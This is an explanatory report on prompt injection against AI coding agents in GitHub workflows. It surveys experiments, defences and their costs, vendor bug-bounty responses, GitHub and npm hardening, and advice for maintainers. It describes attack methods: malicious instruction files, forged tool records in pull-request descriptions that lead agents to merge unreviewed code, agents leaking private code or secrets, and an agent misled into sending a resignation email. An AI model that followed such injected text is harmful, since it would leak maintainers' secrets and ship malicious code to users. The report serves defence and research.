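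These rates are far higher than most others in this field, partly because the conditions favoured the attacker. Liu and colleagues set both editors to run commands without asking, and the developer in the test had already adopted the file. The models date from mid-2025. The researchers also counted an attack as successful if the agent ran the intended kind of command, even if it did not complete the harmful action. This rule raised the rates only modestly. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, 89.6 percent of the attacks counted as successful had carried out the whole action.

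In a smaller test of 20 attacks, between 15 and 19 worked whatever the developer asked for. The context around the harmful request mattered much more, since two of the shortened versions worked once or not at all. Isbarov and colleagues found no such sensitivity, but their paraphrases reworded and reordered a whole instruction file without shortening it. An attacker probably needs a plausible setting for the request more than any particular words.

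Turning off the agent's ability to run commands was not enough either. Liu and colleagues changed the request so that the agent would write the harmful action into the project's source code, where it would run the next time the developer started the program. The agent wrote the harmful code in 277 of 314 tests. Rules about which commands the agent may run would not prevent this, but a person who read the change could catch it.

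### What each defence stopped and what it cost

Isbarov and colleagues tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. They also gave the agent five legitimate tasks, such as checking whether a change fixed a known flaw, to measure how much useful work each defence prevented.

| Defence | Attacks that still worked | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
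| Keep the download step's token off the disk | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Low-cost combination of those three | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Refuse to run for outside contributors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Low-cost combination and refusal together | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |

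Keeping the token off the disk takes a one-line change and had no downside in these tests, so it makes sense with or without an agent. It doesn't protect keys stored elsewhere, such as the one for Google's model. Restricting the agent's tools also stopped the theft of that key, but it stopped none of the four attacks on the agent's judgement, because a reviewer can overlook a flaw without running a forbidden command.

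Removing Markdown files was the most effective of the three simple measures because the instruction files CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and GEMINI.md are all in that format. It also deletes documentation that a reviewer may need to read. The protection is unlikely to last, since vendors keep adding new kinds of instruction file. Gemini CLI already loads custom commands from files in another format. The researchers identified these files as a possible attack route but did not test them.

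Two attacks still worked against the low-cost combination. In one, the outsider used the pull request's description to mislead the review. In the other, a very long description made the agent do a large amount of work at the owner's expense. With Claude Opus 4.7, this cost $1.11 per pull request, or $0.32 if the model declined, so a hundred of them would cost the owner between $32 and $111. That would be annoying for a volunteer project, but much less serious than a stolen publishing token.

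Preventing the agent from running for outsiders stopped every attack in the test because all of them came from outsiders. This rule is sensible for a company whose engineers submit nearly all its changes. In an open project, it prevents the agent from being used on the contributions that maintainers know least about. It also fails if a maintainer has already merged a malicious instruction file.

The score for an agent that can only advise understates the benefit of that restriction. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it achieved its original aim, such as leaking a key or suppressing a finding, and none of those aims required the agent to merge anything. The score therefore doesn't reflect a substantial benefit of the restriction, which is that it prevented the agent from merging a bad change by itself.

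The usefulness scores are rough because each of the five tasks counts for 20 percent. Restricting tools and removing Markdown files each made one task fail, but only one task failed when the two were combined, so it was presumably the same task each time. A maintainer could not use these figures to predict how much help a project would lose.

The tests also excluded both attacks that arrive through issues, so they did not measure how well any defence protects an issue-sorting agent like Cline's. Restricting such an agent's tools should help for the same reasons, but how much is unknown.

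### Forged records instead of instructions

Most attacks in these experiments gave the agent instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes attacks that give it false information instead. An agent relies on records from its tools, such as who wrote a comment or what an earlier check found. The attacker writes text that the model mistakes for such a record, so the agent continues the user's task but works from forged evidence.

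The researchers demonstrated this on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. A developer asked the agent to review a stranger's pull request and merge it if it was safe. The pull request's description contained a forged record of a harmless change, but the real change was malicious. The agent concluded that it had already examined the code. It judged the code safe and moved to merge the real change, which it had never opened.

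By default, all three agents ask the developer for permission before merging. But the agent based its explanation on the forged record, so the developer would see a plausible reason to agree. Choi and colleagues conclude that confirmation alone cannot prevent the attack. They did not test this on real developers, some of whom would presumably look at the code first. Those who did would find the malicious change, but the agent would then have saved them little work. In an unattended workflow with permission to merge, nobody would have the chance to check the code before the merge.

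The demonstrations show that the attack is possible but not how often it works. To measure that, the researchers adapted AgentDojo, which simulates services such as email and banking, and used GPT-5.2 as the agent. With no added defence, 0.2 percent of the 935 attacks that gave the agent instructions succeeded, compared with 49.1 percent of the 108 attacks that forged data.

Several existing defences did little against the forgeries. A prompt-injection filter caught about a third of the ordinary attacks and none of the 108 forgeries. Another defence uses a second model to check whether the agent's actions match the user's request. It reduced the success rate only to 45.4 percent, probably because the actions did match the request.

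One defence stopped every forgery by tracking which information came from outsiders and strictly limiting what the agent could do with anything derived from it. Under this defence, the agent completed only 36.5 percent of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5 percent without it. A much lighter defence attached unpredictable labels to genuine records so that an attacker could not easily imitate them. With this defence, the agent completed 83.3 percent of its tasks. It cut successful forgeries to 28.7 percent, which is still far too many for an agent that can merge code.

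These percentages shouldn't be read as success rates for workflow agents. They come from one model in simulated offices and banks, and Isbarov and colleagues found in their comparison that AgentDojo was a poor predictor of results in pipelines. But the gap between the two kinds of attack is too large to dismiss. It makes the GitInject results less reassuring, because a model that refuses every instruction in a pull request's description might still treat a forged record there as true.

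### Whether stronger models are safer

The public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues compared 13 models under much greater pressure than the other studies did. Of its 41 scenarios, 15 involved coding agents, and the rest involved agents that used tools such as email or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, contestants had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and leave any sign of it out of its final message to the user. About 3 percent of all attempts succeeded.

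Attacks on coding agents succeeded least often, at 2.51 percent, compared with 4.82 percent for agents using other tools. The researchers built the coding scenarios from records of real coding sessions and suggest that the scenarios more closely resembled the models' safety training. That would be encouraging for the security of workflow agents, but contestants chose where to spend their effort, which may also have affected the rates.

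More capable models were not reliably safer. The researchers found only a weak relationship between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and it could easily be due to chance (a correlation of -0.31, with a p-value of 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had nearly the same science score, about 85 percent, but attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time on Gemini and 4.8 percent on Kimi.

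Anthropic's more capable models resisted attacks better. Attacks succeeded 1.3 percent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0 percent against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5 percent against Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training affect its resistance more than its general ability does. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate effect of ability, but the large differences between equally capable models are hard to explain except by family and training.

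The researchers also tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus. An attacker who finds a way past the most resistant model can therefore probably use it widely. Of the collected attacks, 16 percent worked on Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, compared with 45 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

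Isbarov and colleagues found less improvement in Google's models. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused every instruction in pull requests and issues, which the two Flash models had not done, but it followed both instruction files. The studies don't necessarily conflict, because the contestants' text reached the models as material they came across while working, not as guidance from a project's owners. A developer can make a model much better at resisting one kind of text without improving its resistance to the other.

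Anthropic's later tests suggest that its models have continued to get better at resisting attacks. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that hosted the competition, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0 percent against Opus 5, according to The Decoder. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6.

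Even here, the most capable model was not the most resistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes Fable 5 as the more capable model overall, but Fable 5's Gray Swan figure was slightly higher, at 2.8 percent. The difference may be too small to mean anything. The INFUSE benchmark is a clearer exception, because the small GPT-5-Nano did better on it than GPT-5.4.

Results for a single model also vary widely with the test. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8 percent of first attempts succeeded, rising to 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that 7.03 percent of single attempts succeeded in a coding environment where the attacker could adapt to the model's defences. Anthropic's added safeguards reduced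 that to 2.09 percent. The coding results for the two models may reflect different attackers and tasks, so they do not show that Opus 4.8 is less safe at coding than Opus 4.6.

The studies agree that the choice of model matters and that no developer's models are immune, but they differ on how much a maintainer gains by upgrading. The results for Claude are encouraging. However, Liu and colleagues found that the safer model in one editor was not the safer one in another, and Choi and colleagues misled GPT-5.2 about half the time even though it refused nearly every instruction. A project that switches to a newer model can reasonably expect it to ignore more of the instructions that strangers put in pull requests, but none of these results would justify also giving the agent a publishing token.

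## How vendors, maintainers and platforms responded

Better models alone don't protect projects enough, so projects also depend on vendors and platforms to limit what a misdirected agent can do. Vendors responded to most of the product flaws researchers reported, sometimes within days, but were much less consistent about telling customers about them. GitHub made the broadest changes, because its new defaults also protect projects that have never used an agent.

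### What happened to the reports

The table covers the four sets of findings about agent products. "Comment and Control" and Meged's August research each examined three products, and each vendor decided separately how to respond.

| Finding | Reported | Vendor's change | Bounty | CVE or advisory | Vendor's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code component, exception for apps | 12 January 2026 | Fixed 16 January, with more fixes until April | $3,800 plus $1,000 | None mentioned in the researcher's June article | Accepted the flaw as its own |
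| Comment and Control, Claude Code Security Review | October 2025 | Blocked one command and revised the documentation | $100 | None by mid-April 2026 | The tool was not built to resist prompt injection |
| Comment and Control, Gemini CLI component | Unknown | Added warnings to the agent's instructions | $1,337 | None by mid-April 2026 | Accepted the report |
| Comment and Control, Copilot agent | Unknown | Promised to explore further restrictions | $500 | None by mid-April 2026 | A known limitation of the design |
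| August research, Claude Code | Unknown | Several patches, the Hugging Face flaw in version 2.1.163 | Unknown | CVE-2026-54316, 23 June 2026 | Accepted the flaw as its own |
| August research, Gemini CLI | Unknown | Fixed in version 0.39.1 | Unknown | Advisory 24 April 2026, CVE-2026-12537 on 24 June | Only unattended use was affected |
| August research, Codex | Unknown | Changed its own workflow | Unknown | Warning in the documentation | The workflow needed changing, not the product |
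| GitLost | Before 6 July 2026 | No code fix | Unknown | None from GitHub in early July | Its guidance recommends minimal permissions |

RyotaK calls Anthropic very responsive. After closing the exception for apps, it made further fixes from February to April as RyotaK found ways around the earlier ones. RyotaK had reported the unsafe example workflow on 17 January, a month before the unauthorised Cline release. A public warning at that point might have led other projects to check their settings, although Cline had already failed to answer a direct report about its own workflow.

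The bounties bear little relation to the severity ratings. Anthropic rated RyotaK's findings 7.8 out of 10 and paid $4,800 in total. It rated Guan's attack on Claude Code Security Review 9.4, or critical, and paid $100. Anthropic may have paid less for Guan's attack because it had never meant that tool to withstand prompt injection, whereas RyotaK had defeated an access check that customers were supposed to rely on. RyotaK argues that researchers have too little incentive to study supply chain security, and a $100 payment for a critical flaw supports that argument.

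Guan's account, which ThreatCluster copied, gives the amounts of all three Comment and Control bug bounties. It lists Google's as $1,337, and Lyons (2026) reports the same figure in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, but The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes the amount as undisclosed.

GitHub initially closed Guan's report about Copilot. It called the problem a known issue that posed no significant security risk, and said it could not reproduce the attack. Guan then showed from Copilot's code that GitHub had built a filter specifically to keep these secrets from the agent's commands, which was good evidence that GitHub did consider their exposure a risk. GitHub reopened the report and paid the bounty in March 2026.

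### Why a quiet fix can miss careful projects

Lyons reports that none of the three vendors had issued a CVE identifier or a public advisory for Guan's findings by 15 April 2026. Google and Anthropic published records for Gemini CLI and Claude Code in the following months, but those describe the flaws Meged found, not Guan's.

This matters most to projects that follow standard security advice and pin a component to an exact version. Pinning would protect them if an attacker altered Anthropic's component, but it also keeps them on a flawed version until somebody updates it. Projects that used the moving version name "v1" would receive even a quiet fix automatically. Guan told Lyons that some users were pinned to vulnerable versions and might never know that they were exposed or under attack.

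Automated updates only partly solve this. Dependabot proposes a fix immediately if a published advisory identifies it as a security update. Without an advisory, Dependabot handles the fix like any other new version, and since July 2026 GitHub has made it wait at least three days before proposing those.

An advisory can also prompt people to check whether an attacker has already stolen their keys. According to Lyons, an attacker who targeted Claude through a pull request title could then restore a harmless title, close the pull request and delete the agent's comment. Without an advisory, a maintainer who saw only a routine update would have no reason to replace the project's keys.

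Anthropic's record of the Hugging Face flaw was more useful. MITRE lists the affected versions of Claude Code, from 0.2.54 up to the fix in 2.1.163. In an advisory reproduced by GitLab, Anthropic says users with automatic updates already had the fix and tells everyone else to update. But other companies also bundle Claude Code into their products. Red Hat found that OpenShift Dev Spaces, which provides ready-made workspaces for programmers, shipped version 2.1.138. Red Hat had no workaround that met its standards, but customers could at least find out that they had an affected copy.

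Google published its Gemini CLI advisory on 24 April, according to GitLab's advisory database. The flaw still had no CVE identifier when The Hacker News (2026) reported it about a week later. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, dates the CVE record to 24 June in its entry *CVE-2026-12537* (2026). A company that tracked vulnerabilities only by CVE could have missed this maximum-severity flaw for two months.

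Even then, the company might have misjudged the urgency, because INCIBE scores the flaw 10 out of 10 ("critical") on the newer version of the severity scale but 7.8 ("high") on the older one. The vendors acknowledged the possible damage. SecurityBrief quotes an analysis in which Anthropic acknowledged a risk to the repository's token and any secrets in the workflow, and reports that Google classed the potential impact as "supply chain compromises".

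### When the customer chose the setting

Vendors can fairly argue that some reports describe a customer's decision rather than a product flaw. Advisories usually list a version to install, but no update to GitHub Agentic Workflows could determine whether a company meant to let its agent read private code. Expert Insights notes that GitHub's guidance already recommended minimal permissions and limited access to secrets. The customer in Levi's demonstration had given the agent much more access than it needed to answer a public issue.

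Noma says it told GitHub about GitLost before publishing, and The Next Web reported in July that GitHub had not documented the problem. GitHub could still have warned customers about agents that have access to private repositories and reply to strangers in public. Customers could have checked their own workflows against that warning more easily than they could apply general advice about minimal permissions.

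Anthropic put the responsibility on customers more bluntly. Its documentation for Claude Code Security Review says the tool "should only be used to review trusted PRs" and recommends requiring a maintainer's approval before workflows run on outside contributions. According to Lyons, Anthropic revised this part in November 2025, after Guan's report. Customers who had already installed the tool would have needed to reread the documentation to see the new advice.

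The argument is much weaker when customers copied the unsafe setting from the vendor, as they could have done with Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues. RyotaK objects that limiting the agent's permissions could not make that workflow safe, because it also needs the project's Anthropic key. Anyone who stole the key could use it whatever the agent's GitHub permissions were.

OpenAI's response to Meged left similar problems in other projects unresolved. ThreatCluster's *Vulnerabilities in AI Coding Tools Expose GitHub Secrets to Attackers* (2026) reports that the Codex problem required workflow changes instead of a product update, and that Novee had found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. The maintainers of those repositories would have had to hear about the research or notice the warning in OpenAI's documentation, then recognise that it applied to their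 own workflows.

nnU-Net is a better precedent. Its flaw was also an unsafe workflow setting, but it has a CVE record that identifies the setting and the release that corrected it. Vendors could publish similar notices about settings in their customers' workflows, even when the remedy is to change a permission and not to install a new version.

### Controlling who can start a privileged workflow

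Anthropic added checks on who starts Claude and what it reads, which close the routes RyotaK used to get an outsider's text into a trusted run. Anthropic also removes secrets from the environment of commands that Claude starts. Maintainers can still let anyone start the agent, but RyotaK advises against this even in workflows with few permissions.

These fixes have needed further fixes. Removing secrets from the commands' environment does not restrict Claude's file-reading tool, which Microsoft showed could open sensitive files on the runner. The August flaw that let a user with only the "triage" role influence a privileged run was in version 1.0.185, a much later version than the one in which Anthropic finished fixing RyotaK's findings. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* reports that Anthropic rated the flaw 7.5 (high).

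CodeAnt AI explains why such checks are difficult to get right. A maintainer may authorise a run, for example by adding a trusted label, while other people continue to add comments. The harness has to apply the permission only to the text that existed when the maintainer gave it. If it uses the time of somebody else's later action, it can let in comments that the maintainer never saw.

In June, GitHub made it harder for projects to run a stranger's code by accident. By default, the standard workflow step for downloading a project's code no longer fetches code from an outside copy of the project when an event that attackers commonly exploit triggers the workflow. GitHub also applied the change to older versions of the step. This default could have prevented the theft at Trivy, where a workflow gave outside code the project's permissions. It might also have kept the attacker's replacement CLAUDE.md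 from reaching the agent at ambient-code, if that project used the standard step.

The change would not have helped Cline, whose agent read the attacker's instruction in an issue title. It also doesn't stop an agent with no access to secrets from loading a stranger's instruction file during an ordinary review. In the GitInject experiments, loading such a file was enough to mislead Claude. Maintainers can turn the protection off, and some will have legitimate reasons to do so.

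Another change in June lets administrators set rules for who can start workflows and which events can start them. The rules can cover one repository, an organisation or an enterprise, so a company can protect itself from a single team's careless configuration. An open project that wants an agent to answer strangers' bug reports gains less, because it has to let strangers start the workflow.

### Separating everyday jobs from releases

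GitHub's June cache rule blocks the route the Cline intruder probably used to get from the issue-sorting job to the nightly release. The rule depends on which event starts a workflow. Jobs started by a schedule, a manual command or a change to the project's code can still write to the main branch's cache. Ordinary pull request jobs can also save files, but only to a separate area.

The rule does not depend on what an agent reads. A scheduled agent that summarises the week's bug reports may read as much text from strangers as one that runs when somebody opens an issue, but only the scheduled agent can write to the shared cache. Most GitHub Agentic Workflows with recent logs had run on a schedule. That product has other protections, but an agent in an ordinary scheduled workflow may not.

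trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* identifies further exposure. GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run on their own machines, does not have the same restriction, and some publishing jobs still reuse files that other jobs can change. Detecting an attack afterwards is difficult, because a poisoned cache entry looks like a legitimate one in GitHub's listing and the audit log does not record who wrote it. trackr.live therefore prefers prevention, including a CodeQL check for workflows that are open to cache poisoning. That check is more relevant to a release pipeline than CodeQL's newer prompt injection check, which examines applications.

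A firewall could block a different part of an attack, the connection that carries stolen secrets out. GitHub's network firewall for Actions is in technical preview and so far only logs connections, but GitHub plans to let projects block them. Maintainers could use the logs to spot a workflow contacting an unfamiliar server, but would be much less likely to spot an attack like Comment and Control, in which the agent sent secrets out through GitHub itself.

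### Making stolen publishing credentials less useful

GitHub says attackers steal secrets partly to publish malicious packages from their own machines. The attacker who stole Cline's secrets did much the same. GitHub considers removing long-lived credentials from the pipeline the most important step a project can take.

Trusted publishing makes this possible. npm, PyPI (the main Python registry) and several other registries support it, according to jp-my-blog's *Securing the Open Source Supply Chain Across GitHub*, a summary of GitHub's advice. GitHub worked on this with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). In April 2026, npm extended trusted publishing to projects that build on CircleCI, a competitor to GitHub Actions.

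Trusted publishing also helps outsiders notice a suspicious release, because they can see when a package suddenly stops using it. StepSecurity flagged the unauthorised Cline release partly for this reason. But trusted publishing could not protect Cline while an old token still worked, and it cannot detect that an attacker has taken over the pipeline. trackr.live describes a related weakness in signed build records. In the attack it examines, the record correctly identified the pipeline that built the package, but the pipeline had used poisoned files.

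In May 2026, npm introduced staged publishing, which partly addresses this weakness. When a project turns it on, npm holds each new version until someone approves it with a second form of authentication. The attacker in the Cline incident bypassed the project's own approval step by uploading directly to npm, but with staged publishing on, that upload would probably have needed approval too.

Staged publishing is optional, and it stops a bad release only if the approver recognises it. Cline published a nightly version, so somebody would have had to approve a package every day. People who do that for months may stop looking closely, much as developers do when an agent repeatedly asks for permission. A project could reduce the burden by publishing nightly versions as a separate package and requiring approval only for production releases.

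Since June, GitHub has also let enterprise administrators revoke all of a user's GitHub credentials at once. This would help after a campaign like wfx-loot, which relied on stolen accounts, but it would not have corrected Cline's mistake, because the token that remained valid was for npm.

### Slowing down a malicious release

In npm version 12, GitHub is turning off install scripts by default. These scripts run automatically when somebody installs a package, and both the unauthorised Cline release and the malicious Nx versions depended on them. Users can approve specific scripts, because some popular packages need them. The change gives defenders more time, but an attacker could still put harmful code in the program itself, where it would run the first time somebody used the package.

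Dependabot's three-day wait serves a similar purpose. The unauthorised Nx and Cline releases were each available for less than a day, so Dependabot would not have proposed updating to either before the maintainers responded. But the wait does not protect people who install a program themselves, as many Cline users presumably did, or editor extensions that download their own components.

InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reports disagreement about whether delays are the right approach. A delay protects users only if somebody finds the problem in time. Companies such as StepSecurity make this more likely by inspecting new packages without waiting for victims to complain. But a subtle change could easily go unnoticed for longer than three days.

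A signature can show who published a package or which pipeline built it, and a missing signature can reveal that an attacker uploaded the package from another machine. Signatures cannot show that the code is harmless, so projects have good reason to use delays as well.

In October, GitHub introduced lockfiles for workflows, which protect against tampering with the components a workflow uses. Like any pin, a lockfile also keeps a vulnerable version in place, so projects that adopt lockfiles have an even greater need for clear advisories from vendors.

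InfoQ notes that many of GitHub's changes alter defaults instead of adding options. Changing defaults is particularly useful here because so many workflow flaws came from maintainers copying an example and never revisiting it. The cache restriction applied to those projects automatically, which an optional setting would not have done. However, a new default can break legitimate work, and GitHub acknowledged that its cache rule would make caching worse for a small set of workflows.

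### What GitHub Agentic Workflows leaves to its customers

GitHub Agentic Workflows already separates the agent from the model company's key and from the job that makes changes. In June, GitHub (2026) said that the workflows the product generates also follow an organisation's existing policies for Actions. Companies therefore do not have to build separate controls for their agents.

These safeguards are better at limiting what an agent can change than what it can reveal, so they did not stop GitLost. Customers cannot avoid such a leak just by changing the event that starts the agent. In the published demonstration, Levi started the agent by assigning an issue, and Levi says other events produced the same leak in tests.

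A customer can prevent that leak by using a separate agent for each job. One could answer the public with access only to public material, while the other searched private repositories and reported to employees. The public agent would sometimes give less informed answers, but an outsider could not persuade it to disclose files it could not read.

### Advice for maintainers

Most official advice about these pipelines predates agents or treats them like any other program in a workflow. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* recommends destroying each runner after its job, restricting its network access and storing no sensitive data on it. It also warns that anyone who can start a workflow has access to the runner's environment. If the workflow uses an agent that can run commands to sort issues, that group may include everyone with a GitHub account.

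Destroying the runner after each job prevents an attacker from staying on it, but the agent can still leak any secret it receives during the job. Maintainers therefore need strict permissions as well. GitHub-hosted runners are already temporary, so the advice to use temporary runners matters mainly to organisations that host their own.

OWASP also recommends that organisations keep a central collection of reviewed workflows and reuse them across their repositories. This would address faulty copies, such as the outdated copies of GitHub's template for summarising issues. A mistake in a central workflow would affect every project that used it, but the organisation could fix it everywhere at once.

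The OpenSSF advisory on hackerbot-claw gives the basic rules, including granting few permissions and letting only trusted callers run sensitive jobs. For individual flaws, CISA records whether anyone has exploited them and whether an attacker could automate the exploit. These assessments can help a maintainer decide what to update first, but they don't explain how to configure an agent. The CVE record for Gemini CLI does direct users to Google's guide on folder trust and to the latest version, according to MITRE.

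Guan compares prompt injection to phishing, in which a message tricks an employee into doing something harmful. Agents have to read issues and proposed changes to do their work, just as employees have to read outside messages. Phishing still works after decades of filters and training, so Guan expects prompt injection to persist too. Guan advises giving an agent only the tools and secrets that a person in the same role would need. For example, an intern who sorts bug reports would not normally receive production credentials.

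Comparing an agent to an intern helps maintainers question a workflow's permissions, but it understates one risk. A suspicious intern might warn the team after the first strange message, while an agent that starts afresh for each issue may not remember earlier attempts. Maintainers should therefore set permissions on the assumption that an outsider can keep trying. They also need to read an agent's warnings, since a refusal may be the first sign that somebody has studied their workflow.

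Human approval remains useful if the approver can see what the agent will read. Anthropic's recommended setting requires a maintainer to review an outsider's pull request before the workflow runs. It does not protect agents triggered by issues, and it would not have exposed the hidden instructions in Guan's attack on Copilot. Guan suggests checking issues already assigned to Copilot for hidden comments. Maintainers can do this by viewing the original text instead of the formatted page.

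## What the record implies for agents with broader authority

Most of the agents in these cases had minor jobs, such as labelling issues or reviewing pull requests. A stranger could do far more damage by misleading an agent that can merge code, publish releases or work across a whole organisation. The argument that such agents will cause serious trouble has four premises: agents have to read outside text, some injections succeed, harm grows with the permissions an agent can reach, and organisations are giving agents more permissions.

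### How far the evidence supports the argument

An agent that handles contributions to an open project can't avoid outside text, because strangers write most of the bug reports. Agents inside companies are less exposed, but they still read dependencies, setup guides and error reports, which outsiders may have written. An agent that only publishes releases may need very little outside text, so its exposure is partly a design choice.

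The evidence that some injections succeed is also strong, since researchers have misled agents from every major vendor. Safeguards outside the model reduce the success rate but don't bring it to zero. In Anthropic's February 2026 tests of an agent operating a graphical interface, attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 57.1 percent of the time even with safeguards on, according to VentureBeat. There is much less evidence about real attackers. The theft at Cline is the only well-documented attack that probably succeeded through injection, so the record isn't enough to estimate how often injections will succeed.

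The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from Britain, the United States, Canada and New Zealand, says an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. In its hypothetical example, a purchasing agent has access to a company's finances, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker who compromises one minor tool the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

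Permissions are only part of the explanation, because a later check can stop an agent from completing what it starts. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) therefore considers the most consequential thing an agent can finish before someone or something else makes an independent decision. By that measure, an agent that prepares a release for a maintainer to approve has much less authority than one that publishes the release itself, even if both can read the same files.

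The claim that permissions are widening is partly a forecast. GitHub now offers Agentic Workflows to every repository on its main service. Rojas reports that the October release added enclaves meant to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories, so GitHub evidently expects customers to use agents across repositories. Willison (2026) wrote in September that Anthropic had recently made auto mode the default in Claude Code, which means a model answers some permission requests. However, GitHub's agents still have read-only access by default, and according to GitHub's documentation, the product does not replace build, test or release pipelines. More projects are using agents, and people are approving fewer of the agents' actions, but none of this shows that projects commonly let agents merge code or publish releases on their own.

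If an organisation gives an agent broad authority with no later check, one successful injection will do more harm than any in the record. Total harm may not rise, however, because models may become harder to mislead and organisations may add checks as they grant more permissions.

### One misled agent with three different permissions

Suppose the small photo-resizing library belongs to an organisation that also keeps private repositories, and a stranger opens an issue that misleads the library's agent. The cases below keep the model, the issue and the chance of success the same and change only the agent's permission. In GitLost, the agent had the second permission.

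| What the agent may do | Worst direct result | Who is affected | Can the maintainers undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a label | A crash report gets the label "question" | The maintainers | Yes, in about a minute |
| Read all private repositories and reply to issues | Confidential code appears in a public reply | The organisation and its customers | They can delete the reply, but not the copies people have made |
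| Publish releases | A tampered version reaches the registry | Everyone who installs it before its withdrawal | They can withdraw it, but not remove it from users' computers |

Suppose, for illustration, that correcting a label takes maintainers one minute and cleaning up after a tampered release takes them 80 hours, or 4,800 minutes, not counting any harm to users. If they switch to a model that strangers mislead a tenth as often, the average cleanup time per attempt falls to a tenth of what it was. But if they also move the agent from labelling to publishing releases, the average is 480 times what it was before both changes. To keep the average from rising, they would need a model that strangers mislead only 1/4,800 as often as the original.

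### Whether anyone expects a complete solution

OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) have all commented on whether prompt injection can be eliminated, and none has promised that it can. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025), OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and wrote that it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026), it added that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible requests. Such attacks are hard to filter because they may contain nothing that looks suspicious. In its August guide for companies, OpenAI still tells them to treat everything an agent retrieves as untrusted.

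The Decoder objects that the comparison with scams shifts responsibility onto users, because people can learn to recognise a scam but only OpenAI can fix its models. This objection is fair for an agent sold to the public as ready for banking, but weaker for a software project, whose maintainers choose the agent's permissions and can limit the damage themselves.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it wrote that a 1 percent success rate for attacks on its browser agent was still a meaningful risk, and that it was not claiming to have solved the problem. No attack succeeded against the later Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which led The Decoder to run the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a true success rate of up to about 2.3 percent would be consistent with that result.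 Attackers also look for cases the tests missed rather than choosing at random.

The NCSC's most direct statement is still a December 2025 essay by David C, one of its technical directors. It describes prompt injection as a residual risk that no product can fully remove, and adds that a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. The essay warns that prompt injection could repeat the history of SQL injection, which became common because developers built databases into websites before they had dealt with the flaw. It took a decade of break-ins to establish better defaults.

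The NCSC issued further advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework, and to begin by asking how much autonomy a system needs. The advice is provisional and will be replaced by formal guidance.

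### Training models to resist

Both OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to resist prompt injection. OpenAI built a language model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacking model writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent against the text and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model then revises the injection and tries again. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to reward the attacks that work, then trains the agent to resist them. In one attack the model found, an email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply.

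OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can read reasoning that the company doesn't show to users. Training also protects projects whose maintainers have never thought about the problem or have ignored a researcher's warning.

Training can only teach a model to resist attacks similar to those already found, and OpenAI acknowledges that firm guarantees are difficult. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted instructions in pull requests but not in instruction files. David C says models lack a built-in separation between instructions and data, and training does not give them one.

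OpenAI combines training with limits on what an agent can do. Its August guide describes a coding agent that is fixing a bug when text in the repository tells it to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. OpenAI calls instructions to the agent a weak defence in this situation. It recommends that the repository's rules block unsafe changes, and that the agent be able to propose a fix but not merge it. The agent might still waste time or suggest something harmful, but the result would not reach users automatically.

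### Limiting what one agent can combine

Meta published a simple rule for designers who assume that some injections will succeed. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of three properties in any one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, normally with a person's approval. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta, which concerns stolen data. Meta's third property also includes any change an agent can make, such as merging bad code or publishing a tampered release.

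A software project could follow the rule by adding a separate release agent that holds the publishing token but reads nothing written by outsiders. This would extend the split between public and private agents that would have prevented GitLost. Meta describes a similar case, an internal coding agent that can change production systems without asking anyone. Software filters everything the agent reads by author, and a person reviews items the filter may have blocked by mistake.

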